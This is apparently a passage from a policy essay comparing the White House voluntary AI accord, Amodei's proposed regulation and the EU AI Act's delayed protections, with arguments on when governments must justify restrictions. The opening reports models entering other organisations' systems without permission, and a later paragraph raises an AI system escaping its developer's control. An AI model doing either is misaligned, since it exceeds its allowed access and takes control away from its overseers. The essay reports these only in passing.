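
Hacking by models is a present harm and may be a sign of worse to come. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. But none of the four layers deals with biased hiring software or deepfake fraud.

On 3 December the White House published deadlines for the accord, which originally had none (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form internal safety teams, hire auditors and announce timetables for technical controls. By the end of January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary,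 and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Auditing is close to a robust measure. Kapoor and Narayanan list auditing, transparency, and legal protection for safety researchers among the policies that people with opposing views of AI can support. How much auditing achieves will depend on what auditors are allowed to examine and whether anyone outside the companies reads their conclusions.

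*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but no legislature has enacted the proposed law. The plan has met with a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

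The EU AI Act covers a much wider range of harms. As Fry explains, it sorts uses of AI into four classes. It bans unacceptable-risk uses, such as social scoring and inferring workers' emotions. High-risk uses, including hiring, education, policing and border control, require risk management and an assessment before sale. Limited-risk uses face lighter transparency rules, and minimal-risk uses face no new rules. The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, separately, according to their capabilities. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce risks to society as a whole.

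Much of this is not yet in force. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that most stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months longer than before. The delay does not apply to the duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI or, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, to the EU's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

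The EU has therefore postponed many of its protections against discrimination, a present harm that researchers can measure, while starting to enforce rules that also cover extreme risks. Supporters of the delay spoke of simplification and competitiveness, according to Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), so the dates alone don't show that fear of extinction crowded out present harms. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The law that postponed these protections also strengthened protection against some present harms by extending restrictions on sexual deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated images of child abuse, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

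### What a government has to justify

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments must explain restrictions to the people affected. They base this on a principle of liberal democracy, stated in AI as Normal Technology, that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think an explanation is most needed when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls unevenly. For example, the burden of a ban on releasing models for anyone to download would fall mostly on small companies and researchers who rely on those models, while any added safety would benefit everyone.

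The principle is harder to apply than it looks, because allowing a dangerous activity can also depend on a controversial belief. If reasonable people can reject an estimate that the probability of extinction is 12%, they can also reject an estimate of 0.01%. People who never agreed to bear the risk might ask why the government let companies impose it on them. The government might answer that a state has a greater duty to justify what it forbids than what it permits. Many people accept this for ordinary risks, but it is less convincing when people cannot avoid the risk.

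Kapoor and Narayanan's essay on extraordinary intervention gives a more practical test. They name three features that raise the standard of justification:

- The government acts on harms it expects, not harms that have occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

Amodei's proposed law has the first feature, since it aims mainly at disasters that have not happened. It lacks the third, because Congress would have to pass it. Whether it has the second depends on the danger. A developer is at most indirectly responsible if a terrorist uses its AI model to make a weapon, but it is the responsible party if its own system escapes its control. A restriction meant to prevent loss of control therefore needs less justification than one meant to prevent misuse.

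A government can meet a high standard for justifying a restriction without an agreed probability of harm. It can show that independent evidence makes the danger plausible, that milder measures would not be enough, and that the restriction would still work if foreign companies ignored it. It can also say where the restriction stops. Kapoor and Narayanan ask this of people who want strong intervention, because otherwise each new technology could permanently expand the government's powers. They point to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software in the 1990s, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. An expiry date would make such a mistake easier to correct, though governments can also err by waiting, as they did with asbestos.

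Voluntary measures avoid the problem of coercion, but they can let a few executives decide how much risk is acceptable for everyone else. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No legislature voted on the accord, and the companies could abandon it without breaking any law.

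Similar doubts apply to rules that a company proposes for its whole industry. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, September 2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests don't show that Amodei's proposals are wrong, but they do mean that a government adopting them should be able to defend them with evidence from people who don't profit from the result.

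Governments also owe an explanation to people whose protection they postpone. The EU's delay will harm some people, such as a job applicant whom a biased program rejects in 2027, just as a restriction on AI models would burden some software companies. The EU can tell the applicant that companies needed more time to comply, but its explanation would be better if it had also estimated how many people the delay would harm and offered them some other remedy in the meantime.
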